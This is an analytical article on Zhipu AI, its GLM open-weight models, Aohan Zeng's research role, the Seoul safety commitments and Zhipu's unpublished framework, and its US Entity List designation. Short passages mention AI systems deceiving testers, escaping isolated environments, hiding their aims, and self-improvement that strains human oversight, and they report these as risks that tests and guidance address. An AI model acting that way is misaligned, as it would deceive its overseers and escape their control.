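# Aohan Zeng and Zhipu AI: the Seoul safety commitments, the US Entity List and the open GLM models

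## Aohan Zeng, the GLM models and views on AI progress

Aohan Zeng is an AI researcher who trained at Tsinghua University in Beijing and became a leading author of the GLM (General Language Model) family of language models. Zhipu AI, the company behind the models, grew out of Tsinghua and uses the brand Z.ai abroad. Most GLM models have open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and if a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. A developer can instead keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which sends a user's text to the company's servers and returns the model's answer. The company can then refuse requests, watch for misuse or switch the model off, but it cannot do any of these things with a copy that someone has already downloaded.

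Zhipu has been under unusual pressure while deciding how openly to release its models. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that 16 AI companies made around a summit in Seoul. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. Zhipu has kept publishing stronger models since then.

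Zhipu was founded in 2019. It came out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, with the professors Tang Jie and Li Juanzi among its founders and Zhang Peng as chief executive, according to the notes for a talk by the Zhipu engineer Yuxuan Zhang (2025), *Z.ai GLM-4.6*. For years its models appeared under the name of a Tsinghua data-mining lab, THUDM. Zixuan Li of Zhipu told the newsletter aiproem that the company bought the Z.ai domain because both "THUDM" and "Zhipu" were hard to pronounce. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* calls it the first listed company in the world centred on models for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across many fields.

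### Zeng's part in the work

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an early paper, contains the most detailed record of Zeng's work. It describes a 130-billion-parameter model of English and Chinese, and was presented in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Tang Jie led the project, and Zeng and Xiao Liu were its two student leaders and the paper's equal lead authors. Both did part of the work as interns at Zhipu. The contribution list names Zeng as a contributor to the model's implementation, architecture and training stability, the monitoring of the main training run, and most of the evaluation.

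The group had the idea for the model in December 2021, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, supported only English and most people had no access to it. At first nobody would pay for a model the team meant to give away. Zhipu eventually sponsored 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, and training ran from 6 May to 3 July 2022.

GLM was originally trained to fill in blanks. The software removes stretches of text from a passage and marks each gap, and the model learns to generate the missing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the text on both sides of the gap. GPT-style models use only the text that comes before. Later GLM models adopted the GPT-style design but kept the name, according to *GLM (Zhipu AI)* on systems-analysis.ru.

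Much of the difficulty was in keeping the run from collapsing. Training error would jump without clear cause, and some runs never recovered. The team found that the gradient, which determines how each parameter changes, usually spiked a few steps before the error jumped. The spikes usually came from the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The team replaced each embedding *e* with α*e* + (1 − α)*e′*, where *e′* is a copy of *e* that the training procedure treats as a constant. The two terms add up to *e*, so the model's output is unchanged, but only the first term passes a gradient back. With α set to 0.1, the table receives a tenth of the usual gradient. This removed most of the spikes, and the final run had only three late ones.

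Zeng also worked on compressing the model, which determined who could run it in practice. The team stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the memory needed to 70 gigabytes, so the model could run on four high-end gaming cards. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 80.2% to 79.5%. The same compression lowered the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model of similar size, from 64.4% to 34.8%.

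Later papers are less informative about individual roles. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists its team alphabetically by first name, so Aohan Zeng's place at the top doesn't indicate the size of Zeng's contribution. *GLM-4.5* (2025) is among the 19 papers on Zeng's profile at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which shows that Zeng was an author but not in what role. The contribution section of *GLM-5* (2026) lists Zeng first among seven tech leads but doesn't explain the order. Zeng therefore helped to lead both the first very large GLM and a flagship released more than three years later.

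### From small open models to open flagships

GLM-130B is a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. The recent flagships are mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers are divided into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In GLM-4.5, each of these layers has 160 experts, of which eight run for any given token, along with one shared expert that always runs. The model has 355 billion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, about 9%. GLM-5 has 744 billion and uses 40 billion, about 5%. Using only some of the parameters reduces the computation for each token but not the memory needed, because the next token may use any expert.

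The models' standing has risen along with their size. In July 2025, GLM-4.5 ranked third among the models Zhipu compared in its own tests on 12 benchmarks. GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to score 50 on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. In late August 2026, its successor GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for first place among open models, KrASIA reported.

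What the public could download at each stage was another matter:

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GLM-10B | Open weights |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Weights for applicants who accepted a no-harm licence |
| March 2023 | ChatGLM-130B | Online service and API only |
| March 2023 | ChatGLM-6B | Open weights |
| January 2024 | GLM-4 | Online service and API only |
| June 2024 | GLM-4-9B | Open weights |
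| April 2025 | GLM-4-0414 | Open weights, MIT licence |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Open weights, MIT licence |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Open weights, MIT licence, and a paid API |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Subscribers first; open weights under the MIT licence three days later |

In 2023 and 2024, the GLM team released the weights of its small models but withheld those of its strongest. Tang's 2024 slides, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, say that ChatGLM-130B and GLM-4 were not open-source but were available through an API. The team's open releases drew more than 10 million downloads in 2023. The *ChatGLM* paper ends with a commitment to the "accessibility and safety" of language models through open release, although the team had not released the weights of the flagship model it describes.

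GLM-4.5 ended the pattern because Zhipu's flagship model was now open. Zhipu had loosened its licence terms shortly before. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on a blog, dates its use of the MIT licence to the GLM-4-0414 models and says the earlier custom licence did not count as open source. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Zhipu released GLM-5 under the same licence for both commercial and noncommercial use, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Unlike applicants for GLM-130B, people who download GLM-5 do not have to promise to do no harm with it.

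Zhipu still holds some things back. GLM-5V-Turbo, which handles images, does not have open weights. Willison (2026) records that GLM-5.2 went to paying subscribers on 13 June and to everybody else on 16 June. The three-day gap lets Zhipu sell early access but gives outsiders very little time for testing.

Many people also lack the hardware to run large open-weight models. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would need roughly 375 gigabytes, more than five times as much as the compressed GLM-130B. Companies and laboratories with their own servers can run a model of this size, as can firms that host it for others, but students with a few gaming cards, the sort of users the GLM-130B team had in mind in 2022, mostly cannot.

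### The case for openness in the GLM-130B paper

The 2022 paper defends open release on safety grounds in its ethics statement and again, nearly word for word, in an appendix on the model's social impact. Liu, Yuxiao Dong and Tang wrote the main paper, while Liu, Zeng and Zhengxiao Du wrote the appendices. The appendix version is probably the closest thing to Zeng's own words on risk, though Liu and Du also wrote it.

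Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the model for telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and harassment, but they reject restricted access as the answer. They argue that only governments and large corporations can afford to train such models, and that nothing guarantees those organisations will behave well. People without access, they add, cannot recognise the role a language model plays in a harm. If the weights are open, researchers can examine the model's internal states, study its flaws and build tools that detect machine-written text. They conclude that wider access gives "better defense against potential harm".

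The premise about money has held up well. GLM-130B trained on 400 billion tokens and GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion, about 70 times as many, so it has hardly become easier for an organisation to train a leading model. The conclusion is shakier, because it requires defenders to gain more from access than attackers do, and the authors offer no evidence of that. The assumption was also less risky in 2022. GLM-130B answered 44.8% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%, and the harms considered then were mostly harmful pieces of writing. The GLM-5 team describes coding agents that work on their own for hours. Having the weights may help researchers study such an agent, but a hospital or water company under attack from one needs patched software and people to run it, which the weights don't provide.

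The paper does report tests for bias and toxicity, which Zeng and three others ran. CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs, measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite, so lower scores are better. GLM-130B scored 65.8, GPT-3 67.2 and OPT-175B, Meta's open model, 69.5. GLM-130B did worse than GPT-3 on nationality and no better on religion. The authors suspect that training in two languages dilutes stereotypes drawn from American society, and they admit that the model may have Chinese biases for which no test yet existed. For toxicity, they gave the model 10,000 opening phrases and generated 25 continuations of each. It produced toxic text less often than GPT-3 at every level of prompt toxicity.

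These results show how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The tests don't measure how much it would help someone like the fraudster in the ethics statement. The safeguard against such a person was the licence, in which applicants were asked to promise not to use the model for harm. The team had also dealt with gated access as applicants, and a footnote mentions that applications to use OPT-175B had gone months without approval.

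Two years later the safety work was broader but similar in kind. For GLM-4 the team filtered sensitive keywords and blacklisted websites out of the training data. It also kept a red team that tried to provoke unsafe answers, and used the findings in further training. On SafetyBench, a Chinese-language test from which the team had dropped the most sensitive questions, GLM-4 scored 87.2, compared with 87.5 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 89.7 for a version of GPT-4. The test's seven categories include offensiveness, mental health and privacy, but none measures whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers.

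### Views on progress

There is no known statement by Zeng alone on AI safety, risk or the pace of progress, but Zeng has co-authored research that bears on the pace of progress. In a 2024 paper, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang studied why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They tracked pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Zeng and colleagues summarise the work in the *ChatGLM* paper, writing that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, perform alike when they have the same loss. On some tests, including MMLU, scores stay at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, then rise.

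If that is right, a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, since a smaller model can match a larger one with more training. Jumps in ability also become less mysterious, but they are still hard to predict, because the summary gives no way to work out the threshold for a given ability beforehand.

GLM-130B was still improving on MMLU when its time on the computing cluster ran out, and the paper concluded that better architectures, better data and more computing all deserved investment. The GLM-5 paper opens by saying that AGI requires "not only scaling model parameters" but also more efficient designs and a rethinking of "autonomous improvement". The same team has stated that scaling remains one of the most important routes to better models. GLM-5 combined scaling with greater efficiency. It has twice the parameters of GLM-4.5, and it uses a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek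 that selects which earlier tokens to attend to, cutting the attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. The team also rebuilt its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks, so that generating attempts and updating the model can run at the same time.

Zhipu's leaders have said more about AI progress than Zeng has, but they speak for themselves and not for him. According to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), CEO Zhang Peng thinks superintelligence, or AI that outdoes humans, may arrive by 2030 but will probably surpass people only in some respects. He also considers the concept too vague for a precise date. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang was asked whether computing power, data or algorithms hold AI back most, and he said the bottleneck changes over time.

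Tang Jie's remarks are harder to fit into one outlook. In January 2026, the month of the listing, Tang doubted that China was closing the gap with the United States in AI. A month later the GLM-5 team reported results on eight benchmarks that were, on average, comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These results do not refute Tang, since benchmarks compare only released models. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported that Tang argued in July that security in AI comes from openness, not barriers. Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

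By the autumn Tang was talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them. The DIGITIMES reporter Levi Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang called it a critical path to AGI that could transform research and would create new risks for human oversight. Zhipu has chosen to pursue it, and wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026) surveying Chinese opinion. Tang's autumn warning is hard to reconcile with the July argument, because overseeing a self-improving system requires someone to be able to pause or withdraw it, and a developer gives up that power over every copy when it publishes the weights.

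## What Zhipu promised in Seoul and what it has done since

Zhipu made its promises on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 signatories. Ten came from North America (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and one from France (Mistral AI). Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, called it imperative to develop safety measures that align AI with human values, in a statement included in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

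### What the signatories agreed to do

The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to assess the severe risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. For instance, a company might decide not to tolerate a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen unless safeguards reliably prevented this. Each company has to explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models are to those thresholds.

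Each company must also decide in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguard can do that, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining commitments, on accountability and openness, are that companies assign people and money to the work, explain what part outsiders play in it, and tell the public how they are carrying out the other commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

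Each company promised to publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This is the easiest promise to check, because it has a deadline and should have produced a document.

The Seoul commitments are expressly voluntary and have no legal force. There is no penalty for breaking them, and no body is responsible for checking compliance. They also apply only to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company whose models trail the leaders could therefore argue that the promises about risk do not yet apply to it. Zhipu could have made that argument fairly easily in 2024, but it became harder in February 2026, when GLM-5 roughly matched leading American models on benchmarks. All 16 companies, however, promised a framework by the same date, wherever their models ranked.

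### The case for signing

Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, accepted the same written standard as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when it signed. By contrast, the US and Chinese governments had agreed on little about advanced AI beyond the need for a human to make decisions on nuclear weapons, as Singer (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. A voluntary standard can still be useful if outsiders hold companies to it. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

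In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar AI Safety Commitments, announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to build up their safety organisations. Some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text, and Singer sees good reason to believe that Seoul directly inspired it. Zhipu appears to have signed this pledge too, since Singer counts 16 of the 17 companies as new to such promises and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had already made them.

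The Chinese commitments contain more on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and they include a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which is directly relevant to Zhipu because it releases its model weights. But they lack the central part of the Seoul text, the thresholds and the steps to take when a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese pledge may still have more influence in China. The industry alliance that led it had helped to produce recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were later built on them.

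It is hard to say how much of this Zhipu's signature caused. The shared wording is good evidence that the Seoul text was influential, but the Chinese companies could have borrowed from it even if Zhipu had not signed. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer does not take the others' absence as proof that they lacked interest. Two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, later joined the commitments.

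### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. A company can set a threshold so high that no model reaches it, or move the threshold when a model gets close. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the pledge on the day but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

The American signatories' actions since then support the sceptics. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The Seoul text contains no exception for a company whose competitors don't pause.

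The frameworks companies have published are also weak by academic standards. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) found that the median framework earned less than a fifth of the available marks. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median.

I would be too quick, though, to conclude from this that publication is worthless.

 

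Anthropic publishes its policy, so critics could see the company loosen its pause commitment. If a company keeps its framework private, outsiders can't assess it or tell when it changes.

### The missing framework

Zhipu does not appear to have published a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tracks the signatories' frameworks. The December 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists ten of the original 16 signatories as having published one. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other four, Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, had published nothing that METR counted. These four come from different countries, so the failure to publish isn't specific to Chinese companies, although two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published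 frameworks either.

In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, however, Zhipu said it had published its framework and was still implementing it. Companies could also answer that they had not yet released an official framework. A list from the Future of Life Institute (2025) that November gave Zhipu the same status. But in its July 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, the institute concluded that Zhipu had no published framework. Zhipu may have meant an internal policy or documents it had prepared for Chinese regulators, but neither would meet a promise to publish.

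Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. This is a reason for some caution about its grades, which depend on the judgment of seven outside reviewers. It matters much less for whether a document exists, since METR had independently reached the same answer. On this evidence, Zhipu was almost 16 months past the Paris deadline in June 2026.

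Zhipu has given two reasons for not publishing a related document, its plan for keeping AGI controllable. When asked in 2025, it said it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached AGI. In 2026 it replied that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained. Neither reason would excuse a missing safety framework. The Seoul signatories expected the science to change and agreed to publish updates explaining any change of approach.

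Zhipu's grades have slipped, as a comparison with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) shows:

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | D | D- |
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D |

Even so, Zhipu came fifth of the nine companies in 2026, ahead of xAI, which has published a framework but failed overall. The reviewers considered Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers and gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. It also answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Zhang Peng personally went further in October 2025 by signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific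 agreement that it could be done safely.

Chinese regulation does not replace the missing framework. Rules from 2023 require AI services to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report to the authorities, but these rules deal with content rather than catastrophic risks. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee published guidance that mentions AI systems deceiving their testers and escaping from isolated environments. The guidance sets no compulsory thresholds for the most powerful models, according to Antipov's article *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) on the Russian security site SecurityLab.

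### What Zhipu tests, and what it publishes

Zhipu's public test results give little sign that it assesses severe risks carefully, which a company could do without publishing a framework. In the GLM-4.5 report, the model scores about 90% on SafetyBench, which the team had also used for GLM-4, but that test does not cover help with weapons or hacking. In the 2026 index, which covered GLM-5 as Zhipu's flagship, the reviewers gave the company an F for risk assessment, and the institute placed it among the companies that offer "little to no substance to assess".

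Zhipu says it has done more safety work than it publishes. In the 2025 survey, it reported training a model to excel at dangerous tasks to see how capable it would become. This test is especially informative for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it in the same way. Zhipu said it had covered biological, chemical and cyber risks, along with persuasion and politics, several of which a safety framework is meant to address.

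In its 2026 answer, Zhipu reported this kind of test for its current flagship in only one area, deceptive alignment and autonomy (whether a model might hide its aims or act outside human control). It no longer listed biological, chemical or cyber tests, and the survey gives no reason. The institute cannot verify such answers. OpenAI, by contrast, published a paper on the biological and cyber tests it had run in this way on gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It did not run them on GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private.

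The research firm SemiAnalysis examined how often Chinese AI companies publish safety test results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. It counted only published results that it could match to a specific model and that covered harmful answers, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

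Only 31 releases (3.6%) passed this test, and nine (1.1%) had results available by launch. When results came later, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that companies could have run tests in private. The percentages also count every release equally, so they reflect a company's general habits more than how it treats its strongest model.

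Antipov reports that only three of the nine sets of results available at launch covered a model's capacity for cyberattacks or biological harm, and that GLM-5.3's came closest to a proper assessment of this kind. GLM-5.3 came out after the institute had finished collecting its evidence, so Zhipu may have improved since it received the F. But such tests show only what a model can do, and without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell what result would have led Zhipu to hold the model back.

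Zhipu has been more specific about protecting its customers' data. In September 2026 it announced a "no data retention" option for companies and developers who use its models through its online platform. With this option, Zhipu does not store their inputs or the model's outputs after processing a request. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) explains the appeal to banks with client records and to technology companies that feed their source code into AI coding assistants. The option improves security because Zhipu cannot later leak data it has not stored, but it has almost nothing to do with the Seoul promises, which concern severe harm from the models themselves.

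Zhipu could show that it met the Paris deadline by producing a safety framework it had published by February 2025, with risk thresholds and the steps it would take if a model reached them. Publishing a framework now would fulfil the promise late. Zhipu's more important promise was not to deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below the thresholds. To check that, outsiders would also need Zhipu's assessment of a particular flagship model against the thresholds, dated before the model's release.

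## The US case for blacklisting Zhipu, the company's reply and the effects

On 16 January 2025, less than four weeks before the Paris deadline for safety frameworks, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. The rule appears in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. BIS did not have to give advance notice or invite public comment.

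### What the rule restricts

The rule added 11 Chinese organisations, ten of which are Zhipu and its subsidiaries. Zhang (2025) also counted ten in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, but Reuters, in a report in Malay Mail, said only that most of the nine organisations listed with Zhipu for AI research were Zhipu entities. The names can be confusing because only seven of the ten contain "Zhipu"; the others are Beijing Lingxin, Beijing Yuanyin and Nanjing Zhihu. In the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, published by the stock exchange operator HKEX, Zhipu confirmed that it and nine subsidiaries are on the list. The remaining organisation, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan, works on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.

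Anyone sending these companies any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) now needs a licence, even for the many everyday items that can normally go to China without one. The EAR cover goods, software and technology of US origin, along with some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Applications face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials will refuse them unless the exporter persuades them otherwise.

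Getting off the list is also harder than getting onto it. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

News reports covered the Zhipu rule alongside other measures that BIS issued that week, and all of them came on top of older controls on chips:

| Measure | Whom it affects | What it restricts |
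|---|---|---|
| Zhipu rule, January 2025 | Zhipu, nine subsidiaries and Keyi Hongyuan | All items under the EAR |
| Sophgo rule, January 2025 | 16 companies in China and Singapore, including the chip company Sophgo | All items under the EAR, with a longer reach over foreign-made goods |
| Chip-factory rule, January 2025 | Factories and packaging firms that export certain advanced chips | Chips suitable for AI, to stop them reaching Huawei |
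| Advanced-chip controls, 2022 and 2023 | Buyers throughout China | Powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

The Sophgo rule reaches further because each entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) has a "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with American technology. None of Zhipu's ten entries has this footnote, although Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reported that Zhipu had received it.

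The China-wide export controls probably matter more to Zhipu's chip supply than its place on the Entity List. BIS introduced the controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Zhipu had finished training GLM-130B on Nvidia's A100 chips three months before the controls began. Once they took effect, sellers needed a licence to supply chips of that class to any Chinese company, so the blacklisting reduced Zhipu's access to chips only where it went further than the controls.

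### The military claim and Zhipu's answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in one sentence why it listed the Zhipu companies, saying they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, said in its *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that the listings sent "a clear message that there are consequences" for supporting that modernisation.

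The argument might be that a model that writes code or summarises documents for a bank can do the same for an army. Zhipu came out of a leading Chinese university and sells to public-sector bodies, and MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) describes it as close to the Chinese government. A company in that position may find it hard to refuse military users, even if it wants to.

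But that argument is about what Zhipu might do. To list a company, the US government must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The rule contains no such facts about Zhipu, and BIS named no military customer, contract, project or model.

It gave more detail about the other companies. It accused Keyi Hongyuan of helping to develop lithography technology for advanced chip factories in China, and the Sophgo group of supplying Chinese public security bodies and posing a risk of diversion to Huawei. It was also publicly known that a chip found in Huawei's Ascend 910B system matched one that Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

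The committee may have seen classified evidence about Zhipu, but nobody outside can assess it. Some later accounts make the charge more definite than the published reason does. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*, for example, reported an allegation that Zhipu was working with China's military. Under the published wording, Zhipu could "advance" military modernisation merely by doing good research that the military then uses, and so could any American company that publishes its models' weights.

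Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis. Its statement, which Geopolitechs reproduced in full, recounts the history of the GLM models and argues that the listing will not materially affect the business because Zhipu has its own core technology at every stage. The statement does not mention the military, even to deny having military customers, and it describes no limit on whom Zhipu would serve. The omission is not an admission, since a charge without details is hard to rebut and a Chinese company that publicly disowned its country's armed forces might face consequences at home. But neither side has given outsiders anything to check. Aohan Zeng has made no known comment.

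### Whether the blacklisting slowed GLM

Zhipu gave a more specific defence in its draft prospectus. It said it had not relied on any item under the EAR between 2022 and June 2025, so being on the Entity List had done it no material harm. The directors expected none in the near future, provided that Washington did not widen the restrictions.

The prospectus is better evidence than a press statement because investors can sue if it is misleading. Its claim is still puzzling, because Zhipu sponsored GLM-130B's training on Nvidia chips in 2022. Somebody else may have owned the hardware. Zhipu buys computing services from outside suppliers, and the prospectus warns that a disruption to those services, or a change in their price, could hurt the business. Renting may let Zhipu avoid the licence requirement, but only while its suppliers can get chips.

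Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025, after the listing in January, was 190.9 million yuan, more than four times the figure for the same period of 2024. Sales abroad also rose, although MLex's warning about business confidence suggested that the listing might scare off foreign customers. Revenue from installing models on the premises of customers in Southeast Asia was 1.1 million yuan in the whole of 2024 and 17.9 million in the first half of 2025. Zhipu also recorded 0.9 million yuan from a group of other countries that includes the United States. These sums are small, and they come only from customers who chose Zhipu anyway, so they do not show how many others the listing put off.

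Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the same six months, which Caixin Global (2025) linked to sharply rising development costs, especially for computing power. The company's cloud service went from a gross profit of 5.2 million yuan to a small gross loss. Not all of this can be blamed on the Entity List, because spending on research and development had already quadrupled in 2024, before the listing. It rose 86% in the first half of 2025.

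There is some evidence of scarcity as well as expense. According to eWeek, the chip controls have pushed Chinese AI companies to use less powerful hardware and invest heavily in efficiency. The *GLM-5* report is consistent with that account. When the team switched the model to DeepSeek's attention method, it used 20 billion tokens of extra training for the main stage, compared with about 944 billion for DeepSeek's own model. The team also judged that DeepSeek's attention layout suited Nvidia's H800 chip but not other hardware, so it cut the number of attention heads (units that compare tokens in parallel) by a third to reduce the work of generating text. However, even a company with all the chips it wanted would like to save money this way.

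The blacklisting did not cut Zhipu off from investors. The company sought about HK$5 billion (roughly $640 million) in its Hong Kong share sale. In June 2026 it planned to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas*. Three months later it raised about $5 billion, $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from bonds convertible into shares. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) lists computing resources and adaptation to Chinese chips among the planned uses. Zhipu may still be unable to buy as much computing as it can pay for.

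GLM improved a great deal in the same period, but this doesn't show that the listing failed, because nobody can observe how Zhipu would have done without it. GLM-5 might have come out earlier, been larger or cost less to train. The listing might also have helped Zhipu in some ways, for instance by making Chinese investors and chipmakers more eager to support it.

A somewhat better test is to compare Zhipu with Moonshot AI, a rival that faced only the chip controls. Zhipu was the first Chinese language-model company on the Entity List, so Moonshot was not on it in January 2025. If the listing had done serious extra damage, Zhipu should have fallen behind Moonshot, yet their best open models tied in August 2026. This is weak evidence because the two companies differ in funding, staff and suppliers, but it suggests that the listing added little to the effect of the chip controls. The comparison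 can't show how much the chip controls themselves have harmed Zhipu, because both companies were subject to them.

### Did Zhipu train GLM-5 on Huawei chips?

Several accounts report that Zhipu built GLM-5 without any American hardware, which would make its claim to be unaffected much stronger. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) states that Zhipu trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, with "zero dependency on NVIDIA hardware". A post on Hugging Face, *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, makes nearly the same claim and attributes it to Reuters.

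The accounts seem to confuse training with inference. Training a model of this size takes many chips working together for a long time, while inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, is much less demanding. Reuters, as quoted by erwald in an online discussion, wrote that Zhipu had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including Huawei's. A reader who misses "for inference" will think the model was trained on those chips. Zhipu had also announced a month earlier that it had trained a different model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips, which probably added to the confusion.

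Zhipu's documents support the narrower claim. The GLM-5 report says the team adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms (Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame) and describes work on low-level code and inference software. The official GLM-5 model card mentions Ascend in its deployment instructions. Neither passage claims that Zhipu trained the model on these chips.

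The report also contains a technical detail that counts against the Huawei story. During reinforcement learning, the team compared programs for selecting the most relevant earlier tokens and found that versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, made the model much worse within a few steps. Ascend chips don't run CUDA, so the team must have done at least some of this work on other hardware. This is very hard to reconcile with "entirely on Huawei", though it doesn't prove that the main training run used Nvidia chips.

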